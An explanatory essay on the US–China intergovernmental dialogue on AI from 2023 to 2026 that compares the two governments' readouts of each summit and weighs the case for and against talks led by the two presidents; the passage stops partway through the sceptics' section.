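# How talent flows, research prestige and leaders' summits shape the US–China dialogue on AI

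## The official US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest AI systems, and since November 2023 their governments have occasionally discussed the technology's risks. The talks began under President Joe Biden, lapsed after 2024 and resumed in 2026 under President Donald Trump. Xi Jinping has been China's president throughout. The talks are not based on a treaty, and nearly every step has come at or within weeks of a meeting between the two presidents. The record consists mostly of a few sentences on AI in longer statements about subjects such as trade, fentanyl and Iran.

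The two governments have different aims. American officials want to keep their country's lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the Trump administration's negotiating with China, told CNBC in November 2026, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). In the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks. Chinese officials object to US limits on the sale of advanced chips. They also want a say in global AI rules, and at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, by Asia Times' (2026) count. Their aims overlap with those of the US on misuse. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the spread of powerful systems has made both governments more worried about who might abuse them.

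A summit here means a meeting of heads of state or government, usually the US and Chinese presidents, whether it lasts three days or an hour on the sidelines of a conference. A readout is a government's own published account of a diplomatic meeting. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry each write one, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, carries the Chinese version. After bigger meetings, the White House also issues a fact sheet listing the results. The other government doesn't sign any of these documents, so the choice of verbs matters. "The two sides agreed" is a claim about both governments, while "Xi said the two countries should" is a claim only about Xi. If a point appears in both readouts, it is fairly safe to treat it as agreed. If it appears in only one, it may be an accurate record of something the other government would rather not publicize, or it may be wishful,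 and it is rarely possible to tell which from the wording alone.

Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Official talks (Track 1) are between governments, semi-official talks (Track 1.5) include both officials and outsiders, and unofficial talks (Track 2) include only outsiders, such as academics and retired officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, takes part in a Track 2 series on AI and national security. At an event transcribed by Brookings (2025), the head of the American team said the series had held 11 rounds over more than five years. Participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they began writing a glossary. The official talks began later than this series and have been held far less often.

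A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump's reason is that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The official US name for the talks, the SI Dialogue, therefore sounds narrower and more dramatic than their actual subject, which is AI in general.

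### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in nearby San Francisco. According to the White House readout, the two presidents affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through talks between their governments. The Chinese readout listed a government dialogue on AI among areas for cooperation, without limiting it to risk or safety. Press reports beforehand had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but neither government's account contained one.

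The first session took place six months after that sentence. In April 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Xi in Beijing and told reporters that the talks would begin within weeks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’*. American officials then lowered expectations. They told Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, that the two sides would compare their domestic approaches and their definitions of "risk" and "safety", and that nobody expected a joint statement. The Chinese notice, Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), gave a wider agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left room for a complaint about chips. The notice also presented the session as carrying out what the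 presidents had agreed in San Francisco, the name Chinese officials use for the Woodside summit.

The session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, represented the United States. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies. Both Americans worked on technology, whereas Yang specialised in relations with the United States. This may suggest that the Chinese government saw the meeting mainly as part of the bilateral relationship, though it is not unusual for a foreign ministry to lead talks with another country.

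Both governments published polite accounts of the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry described an in-depth, professional and constructive exchange on technological risks and global governance, as reported in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Each account included only its own side's complaint, so either one alone would have misled readers about the disagreement. The Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese had objected to US restrictions on their AI industry.

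The session ended without decisions or a joint statement (China-US Focus, 2024), and both governments said they were satisfied to have exchanged views. It was not a failure by the standard the Americans had announced in advance, but the two governments did not hold a second session while Biden was in office.

### Lima and Busan

The 2024 results came from Biden and Xi's last meeting, on 16 November at the APEC summit in Lima, Peru. According to the White House readout, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons. That makes the Lima statement the firmest the two governments have put in writing about AI in weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an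 analysis from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva session with producing a later agreement. That would make the session more useful than it seemed at the time, but the sequence of events alone does not prove the connection.

The statement also covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and neither government is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It does not address the use of AI before that decision, such as in early-warning systems that detect an attack or in drawing up the options from which a president chooses. It has no provision for checking compliance and no date for another meeting, and Biden left office two months later.

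A gap in the AI talks followed. Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term on 30 October 2025, at an air base in Busan, South Korea, and focused on the trade war. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) begins with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that the United States suspended some of its own measures for a year, including an export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms. The published American terms were commercial, but in the Chinese readout Xi briefly mentioned AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, alongside illegal immigration, telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease.

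On the day the presidents met, an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy held its last session. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), an American non-profit, published the participants' consensus document, which did not bind either government. The participants agreed that both countries treat AI as a core source of future competitiveness, that it brings systemic risks no country can handle alone, and that negotiations involving high-level experts remained a possible way forward.

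### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the presidents' agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The two governments then described the outcome on AI at different times and in different words.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", an invitation to Xi to visit Washington in the autumn, and mutual support for the summits each country was due to host. The American description of the AI talks came from Bessent, who spoke of coming discussions on "AI protocols" and, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, ranked them with trade and investment among the trip's three most important achievements. China confirmed the talks on 19 May, four days after the meetings ended, in reply to a journalist's question. Foreign ministry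 spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to open a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

"Protocols" suggests procedures that both sides follow, such as whom to call and what to tell them, while "dialogue" commits them only to meet. Guo gave no date for a first session, named no officials to lead it, and described its purpose broadly as promoting the development of AI and improving its governance. The safer reading is that the presidents agreed in Beijing to talk, and that Bessent hoped the talks would produce protocols.

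The readouts of this summit differed more sharply on other subjects. Fox News (2026) noted that the White House account of the main meeting left out Taiwan, which was central to the Chinese account. Both governments routinely leave out what they find awkward, so a point about AI that is missing from one readout may have been omitted for that reason. American specialists were unenthusiastic about the summit as a whole. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals, and contributors to *Forum*, a collection of expert comment from Stanford University's DigiChina project, were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

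### New York and Washington, September 2026

Two months later, on 21 July, Reuters reported that the governments planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, which would make them the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda. Intellectual property was an American grievance, and Bessent had said that officials had evidence of American language models built into Chinese systems without permission. Analysts expected China to ask how the United States meant to oversee the release of its most powerful models, particularly Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability from the American company Anthropic. Chinese state media and commentators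 explained the timing differently, saying that the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared losing ground.

Bessent met Chinese officials in New York on 19 and 20 September, the weekend before the summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues and called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent concentrated on setting up a line for reporting AI incidents. In Geneva in 2024, the White House's technology staff had met the foreign ministry, but by 2026 AI was part of the trade talks, under a finance minister. This gave the subject a negotiator with direct access to the president, but it also put AI safety alongside tariffs and soybeans, where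 negotiators might one day be tempted to trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the presidents held their main talks at the White House on the 24th. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results late on Friday night, as the visit ended. The Chinese list followed on Saturday, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two texts match almost word for word on AI, which is unusual and suggests that officials had agreed the language beforehand. Both record a new dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and an agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. AI is item seven of eight on the Chinese list, between law enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to the zoo in Atlanta.

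The next exchange "will occur by November 2026" in the American text, as quoted by The Korea Times, and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. Both use the word "next", so the two governments seem to have counted the September talks as an exchange. Neither text names the officials in charge, sets a schedule for the dialogue after November, or defines an incident. Berkowitz noted at the time that nobody had made clear what kind of event would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

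The two governments also use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the US–China SI Dialogue, and according to its fact sheet the two presidents agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Chinese list refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and doesn't mention terminology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that when journalists asked, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", which is a polite way of declining to adopt the term. The name itself matters little, but the episode shows that when the US says "the two sides agreed", it can be claiming more than the Chinese government will publicly endorse.

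The Chinese side added points of its own. As Xi's visit ended, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the presidents had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue mechanisms and to work together to prevent misuse of the technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang said both presidents had also pointed out that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the same talks, summarised in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, attributes that last point to Xi alone. With American chip controls in force, it seems unlikely that Trump would have agreed with it. In the ministry's account, Trump made the more modest point that the two countries should continue their dialogue on subjects including trade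 and AI.

The two militaries also agreed at the summit to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese list presents this agreement separately from the AI channel, and neither government's text connects the two. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the visit as bringing no major breakthrough overall, although analysts in the article saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. By 28 September a Chinese official was describing dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

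### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He said the governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, by the Russian state outlet Sputnik). He also described the incident channel as a direct line for prompt warnings. Testing models before release is a more technical subject than anything in the September texts, and so far only the American side has publicly put it on the agenda.

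Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. It was their third meeting that year. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and warm words despite the move.

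The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. If both governments stand behind it, it goes well beyond Lima. His words, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contain three versions of the commitment:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
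- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The three versions promise different things. The first covers any military decision, including a drone picking a target or a computer routing supplies. The second covers only major actions, and the third covers only the launch of a major operation, so it would not apply to what the machines did afterwards. Bessent did not define "major". "Involved" is also weaker than the wording used at Lima, where humans were to keep control, because a tired officer who approves one machine recommendation after another is involved in each decision but may not control any of them.

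The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions, weapons or guardrails. It presents the AI measures as Xi's proposal rather than a joint commitment, although it records elsewhere that "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for their relationship.

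Translation also makes the two accounts slightly harder to compare. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which sets Bessent's words beside Xinhua's, has Xi speaking of "security risks" where Xinhua's English text has "safety risks". English readers may associate "security" with armies and "safety" with faulty software, but the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, so the phrase is not evidence of the military understanding.

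Xi quite possibly agreed in the meeting to keep military AI under human control. His sentence about human control of AI in general includes military AI and is compatible with everything Bessent described. Two years earlier in Lima, the Chinese government had also accepted a related but narrower principle for nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing. The new understanding was not part of any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the only public evidence for it is the word of one American cabinet member. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

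The missing definitions matter in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its opponents, and that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI. The American military is moving in a similar direction. Frudd notes that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A rule that humans must be "involved" would probably not restrict most of what either military is planning.

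Trump's own account was even less specific. At the White House on 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but Frudd's report gives no details of them. Some reports mention agreed "minimum guardrails", a phrase found in neither the Chinese readout nor the quoted remarks of Trump and Bessent. Until a government publishes a list, it is best to treat the phrase as a paraphrase of Trump's words. Trump also told a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Yet in Shenzhen that same week he had declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this position with Xi's. Trump's two statements can just about be reconciled if the "moderate regulations" are national ones that happen to be similar.

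### The November exchange and the Miami meeting

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue held the exchange that both governments had promised for November. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a separate working session of officials with an agenda, which is what "exchange" had meant in Geneva. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised exchange might simply be the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent said before leaving for China that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. If that meeting counts, the governments met their deadline with part of an hour-long conversation between the two presidents.

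The presidents chartered the Board of Trade in May and put it into operation in September, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The Chinese commerce ministry announced the date and said that a working group on agriculture would follow. Officials readily announce meetings they want the public to know about, so their silence about the AI exchange may mean that it was confidential, that the leaders' conversation replaced it, or that it was postponed.

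Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Both confirmed the plan in Washington, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. It would be their fourth meeting in eight months. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting. The two governments also have AI work left over from the autumn: setting a date and naming officials for a session of the dialogue, agreeing how the incident channel will work, and putting in writing whatever the presidents said to each other in Shenzhen about the role of humans in military decisions.

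| Date and place | AI in the published record | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside | Both governments: talks on AI. US text only: a focus on risk and safety | Geneva session, May 2024 |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Separate accounts, no joint statement | No second session under Biden |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Both: humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No official AI talks until 2026 |
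| 30 October 2025, Busan | US: trade terms. Chinese: AI among several fields for cooperation | Beijing summit, May 2026 |
| 14–15 May 2026, Beijing | Chinese: a government dialogue on AI. US, from Bessent: "AI protocols" | New York talks, September 2026 |
| 19–20 September 2026, New York | Chinese: "candid" exchanges within trade consultations. US: work on an incident channel | Washington summit, days later |
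| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Both: a dialogue and an incident channel. US only: shared use of the term "SI" | Exchange due in November; no separate session reported |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Chinese: Xi calls for human control of AI. US, spoken only: humans in military decisions | G20 in Miami, 14–15 December 2026 |

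## The case for talks led by heads of state

Officials in both capitals who defend the AI talks usually credit them to the two presidents. They reason that AI safety involves things each country guards closely, such as its weapons, intelligence and best companies, so nobody below the president can offer much. No one has set out this view in full, only in parts in speeches and interviews. Most of the theory behind it comes from political scientists who study crises and Cold War diplomacy.

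Bessent came closest to making the full case in a speech on 10 November 2026. He said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries, and that the AI dialogue had begun at Trump's direction, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He called the presidents' meetings "historic in their frequency". He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He added that the two nations had to show they could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

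Bessent expects the rivalry to continue even if the leaders get along. A year earlier he had said "We're always going to be rivals" while feeling "very good" about the leaders' relationship, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). He had also predicted up to four meetings in 2026. His support for talks also seems to depend on an American lead. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that, two weeks before the September summit, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

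Chinese officials put more weight on duty. Xi said in Washington that the two countries have "both the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Before that visit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, wrote that they should avoid a "silicon curtain" and a "star wars" in AI (ABC Color, *Embajador chino en Washington advierte a EEUU de las "líneas rojas"*, 2026). Afterwards he told Newsweek that they should fit AI with guardrails and brakes instead of racing, according to a Chinese-language summary of the interview on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*喊話中美應為AI安護欄 陸駐美大使*).

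American specialists who favour engagement ask less of the presidents. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be near impossible, but also unnecessary. Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, she said in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the May summit should lay the groundwork for a common understanding of AI's harms and possible countermeasures, without negotiating specific outcomes. In this view, the presidents only need to authorise work that others will carry out, which is a smaller claim than Bessent's and easier to defend.

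### Permission from the top

If the Chinese foreign ministry wanted to promise the Americans prompt notice of a serious accident at a Chinese AI company, it would depend on organizations it can't give orders to. The company holds the information, the internet regulator supervises the company, the science ministry has its own interest, and the army may not want foreigners told anything. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) describes how agencies of equal rank can block one another, so that a dispute moves up the hierarchy until it reaches someone who outranks them all. When the dispute involves both the army and the United States, that person is Xi, who heads the party, the state and the military.

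The official's career incentives also favor talks led by heads of state. If he makes the offer without approval, he gains little if it goes well and takes the blame if it goes wrong. Once Xi has endorsed the idea in front of an American president, delaying becomes riskier for the official than acting on it.

Chinese officials do look to their leaders for political cover. In Shenzhen, Xi said that the key to keeping up the momentum was concrete action on the consensus the two heads of state had reached, according to Xinhua. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation*, published in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, had already described AI cooperation as a step toward implementing that consensus. A month after Xi spoke in Washington of "capability and responsibility", Wang Yi repeated the formula almost word for word to American visitors, according to Xinhua's *China's top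 diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Some of this is ritual, since Chinese officials invoke the leaders' consensus in nearly everything they do with Americans.

The timing of the official talks is better evidence for involving heads of state. The talks lapsed after 2024 and, by Fudan University's account, resumed only through the presidents' meeting in May 2026. Experts kept meeting unofficially throughout the gap, but their meetings did not restart the official talks.

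American agencies also need direction from the top, because few officials want to look soft on China. But a president's approval doesn't settle everything. Two months after the September summit, the two militaries were still working on their promised crisis-communication memorandum, and progress had been slow amid differing views inside the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*.

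### A date on the calendar

Agencies can put off a hard question almost indefinitely. A summit ends the delay because a president wants something to announce afterward. His staff work backward from the date, listing possible results, circulating drafts and asking who objects. Anyone who objects has to tell a president who wants a result, and has to do so before the meeting.

The incident channel shows how quickly talks led by heads of state can produce results. Bessent had talked about AI protocols since May without producing anything in writing. On Sunday 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The presidents met on Thursday, and by Friday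 night a White House fact sheet included the channel. The Board of Trade also went from an idea in May to an agreed start that same September weekend.

The five days probably make the method look a little faster than it is, since American officials may have shown their counterparts a draft well before Bessent mentioned it in public. Deadlines also tend to produce agreements with little detail, because negotiators drop whatever they cannot settle as the date approaches. The channel, for example, came without a definition of an incident.

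Talks led by heads of state favour easy subjects. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times in Shenzhen that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to show results. He thought early successes could build trust for harder subjects. But with those successes to announce, both presidents could also decide they don't need to address the harder ones.

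### Judging the other leader in person

Governments usually judge each other's intentions from a distance, using budgets, deployments and intercepted messages. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how leaders and intelligence agencies made these judgments in the 1930s and the Cold War. The agencies mostly counted weapons, while the leaders gave great weight to their own impressions, especially from private meetings. Marcus Holmes's *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) offers a reason to think those impressions are informative. Drawing on neuroscience, Holmes argues that people unconsciously simulate the expressions and movements of the person in front of them, and so pick up clues to sincerity that a letter or cable does not carry.

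Neuroscientists dispute how much of that ability the brain's mirroring explains. Yarhi-Milo's finding concerns what leaders do, and it doesn't show that they do it well. Neville Chamberlain, for example, came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 convinced that he had met "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

Trump plainly trusts talks between leaders. In Shenzhen he praised his "outstanding personal relationship" with Xi and said the two had talked for two hours at a banquet the evening before, according to Anews' *Trump touts outstanding personal relationship with Xi at meeting in Shenzhen, China* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, has called leader-to-leader relationships "tremendously important".

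Talks between leaders have a narrower use for AI than they had for missiles. Meeting Xi might help Trump judge whether China would exploit American restraint. He can't learn from Xi whether a Chinese company's model is about to malfunction, because Xi doesn't know either. Bessent's list of threats for the talks, as given in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, consists of AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, and neither president is keeping these threats secret.

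### Promises made in public

Rivals who make promises to each other face a commitment problem, because neither can be sure the other will keep its word. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) suggests one way that public statements can help. A leader who takes a public position and later backs down loses standing at home and may lose office, a loss Fearon called an audience cost. The foreign government can see that the leader would face this loss, so it has some reason to believe him. A private assurance gives it much less reason, because a leader can break one without anyone at home noticing.

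Fearon was writing about threats in military crises and expected democracies to have the advantage, since voters can remove a leader who bluffs. Jessica Weeks objected in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many authoritarian leaders also answer to somebody. In a single-party state, the audience is the party elite. It makes a leader's threats more credible if its members can coordinate to punish him, if they dislike seeing him back down, and if foreigners can see both. Weeks found that other states resisted threats from single-party governments about as often as threats from democracies. They resisted more often when the threat came from a personal dictatorship, where nobody can punish the ruler.

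On Weeks's account, Xi's public promises should be somewhat credible because China is a single-party state, where elites can punish a leader who breaks his word. But Xi had presidential term limits abolished in 2018 and has purged many senior officials, so elites are probably less able to punish him than they were his predecessors. In the United States, audience costs deter a president from breaking a promise only if the audience wanted it kept, and many American politicians would applaud a president who dropped an AI commitment to China.

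The theory helps rank the presidents' statements by how hard they would be to abandon. Both governments published the September agreement on an incident channel, so either president would visibly break his word by abandoning it. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions exists only in Bessent's remarks. Xi has promised the Chinese public only that AI in general will stay under human control, so ignoring the understanding would do him very little political harm at home.

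### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

The treaty that abolished a class of American and Soviet nuclear missiles is a good historical example for advocates of summits. Negotiators began talks in November 1981 on intermediate-range missiles, which could strike from or into Europe within minutes. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. They lacked the authority to make the deal themselves, and both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the following year.

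Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, worked with their teams through the first night, mainly on long-range weapons. The next day the leaders agreed in principle to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep only 100 warheads each elsewhere. The meeting collapsed because Gorbachev would accept the package only if Reagan confined his missile-defence programme, nicknamed Star Wars, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and newspapers reported the summit as a failure.

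In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for the intermediate-range missiles, and in July he gave up the last 100 warheads. Negotiators spent the year on details too fine for a president to work through: which missiles the treaty would cover, how to destroy them, and at which factory gates foreign inspectors could be stationed. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

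Only the leaders could have made the large concessions, and the failed compromise of 1982 is strong evidence for that. But their agreement in Reykjavik would have achieved little without the next 14 months of work by people who had studied these missiles for years. The AI talks have involved the presidents but, as far as anyone has announced, hardly any work by negotiators. The comparison also understates the difficulty of the AI talks, because Reagan and Gorbachev were bargaining over missiles their governments owned, whereas private companies build most of the models that worry Trump and Xi.

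Talks between leaders also carry a risk, because their broad authority lets them improvise. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons within ten years, though Reagan had not consulted his military chiefs or his allies. Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David the next month to seek reassurance.

### When the two men leave office

The best-known objection to talks led by heads of state is that they depend on who is in office, and Trump himself illustrated it. He told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Rediff's *'Won't have any problem'*. He meant it as praise, but his term ends in January 2029. If the peace depends on who is in charge, it may not outlast his term, and the Geneva dialogue has already shown that a change of president can disrupt talks.

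The personal tie between Trump and Xi may not hold even while both men remain in office. On 29 September, five days after his talks with Xi at the White House, Trump said he did not intend to work with Xi on governing AI, because American companies might lose their lead if he did, 聯合新聞網 reported. Xie gave his interview about guardrails and brakes the same day.

Defenders of summits can reply that the personal tie between leaders is only a starting point. The presidents use it to set up bodies and channels that officials can run without them, and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The INF Treaty supports this argument. Reagan left office 13 months after signing it, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, yet it remained in force until August 2019, when the United States withdrew under Trump, citing Russian violations. There is also no obvious alternative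 in China, where a ministry is unlikely to build a lasting link with the United States without Xi's approval.

The reply is convincing about how such talks start, but less so about whether the AI dialogue will last. The INF Treaty outlasted the leaders who signed it because it was ratified and had inspectors and a budget. The AI dialogue has nothing comparable yet, and the two presidents have about two years left in office together to build it.

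## The case that talks cannot restrain the competition

People who doubt that the talks can limit AI think more time in office would not help Trump and Xi much. They think each government wants to win at AI more than it wants to slow down, and that neither would hold back its own companies without knowing that the other was doing the same. Since neither can know that, both countries keep developing AI while their presidents meet.

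The public record of 2026 fits this description fairly well. On the morning of his September talks with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same way, according to Reuters' *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Xi took a different position in public that day, saying that AI must stay under human control, but he didn't offer to slow anything down. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'*, neither government had signaled that it intended to slow down, and China saw little reason to because it was behind and closing the gap fast. Ten days earlier, Trump had called efforts to limit AI a conspiracy and said "the only one that is happy about it is China", as quoted in AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump is only partly skeptical of the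 talks, since he plainly enjoys the summits but doesn't want them to produce limits.

Conservative analysts in Washington are less enthusiastic about the summits themselves. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation brief, Harding (2026) advised American officials to doubt that "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails" would change China's behavior. Harding wanted them to define stability as an absence of Chinese coercion, since coercion can continue while leaders talk. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation had pointed out that the American delegation had orders to throw away anything it received or bought in China, presumably for fear of espionage.

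John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told a conference held by Kharon, a sanctions-risk research firm, that the Chinese often "don't live up to their commitments". Some of his colleagues object to talking at all. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders planned a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese experts on AI governance. Representative Pat Harrigan complained that Sanders was offering China a seat at the table while it locked down its own AI companies, according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*.

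The friendship between the two leaders also did not stop parts of Trump's administration from taking a harder line on China. In the weeks before the Beijing meeting, the State and Treasury departments sanctioned Chinese companies, and a White House memo accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* attributes these moves to officials who wanted to undercut a rapprochement. That may be right, although agencies also act on their own timetables.

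### Who gains from delay

Several analysts think the talks are worse than a failure because they give China time. After the Shenzhen meeting, Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said Xi's goal had been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, gave a more sympathetic account of similar behavior. He said the Chinese had learned to keep their side of a promise step by step rather than all at once. That leaves them something to withhold if American policy hardens.

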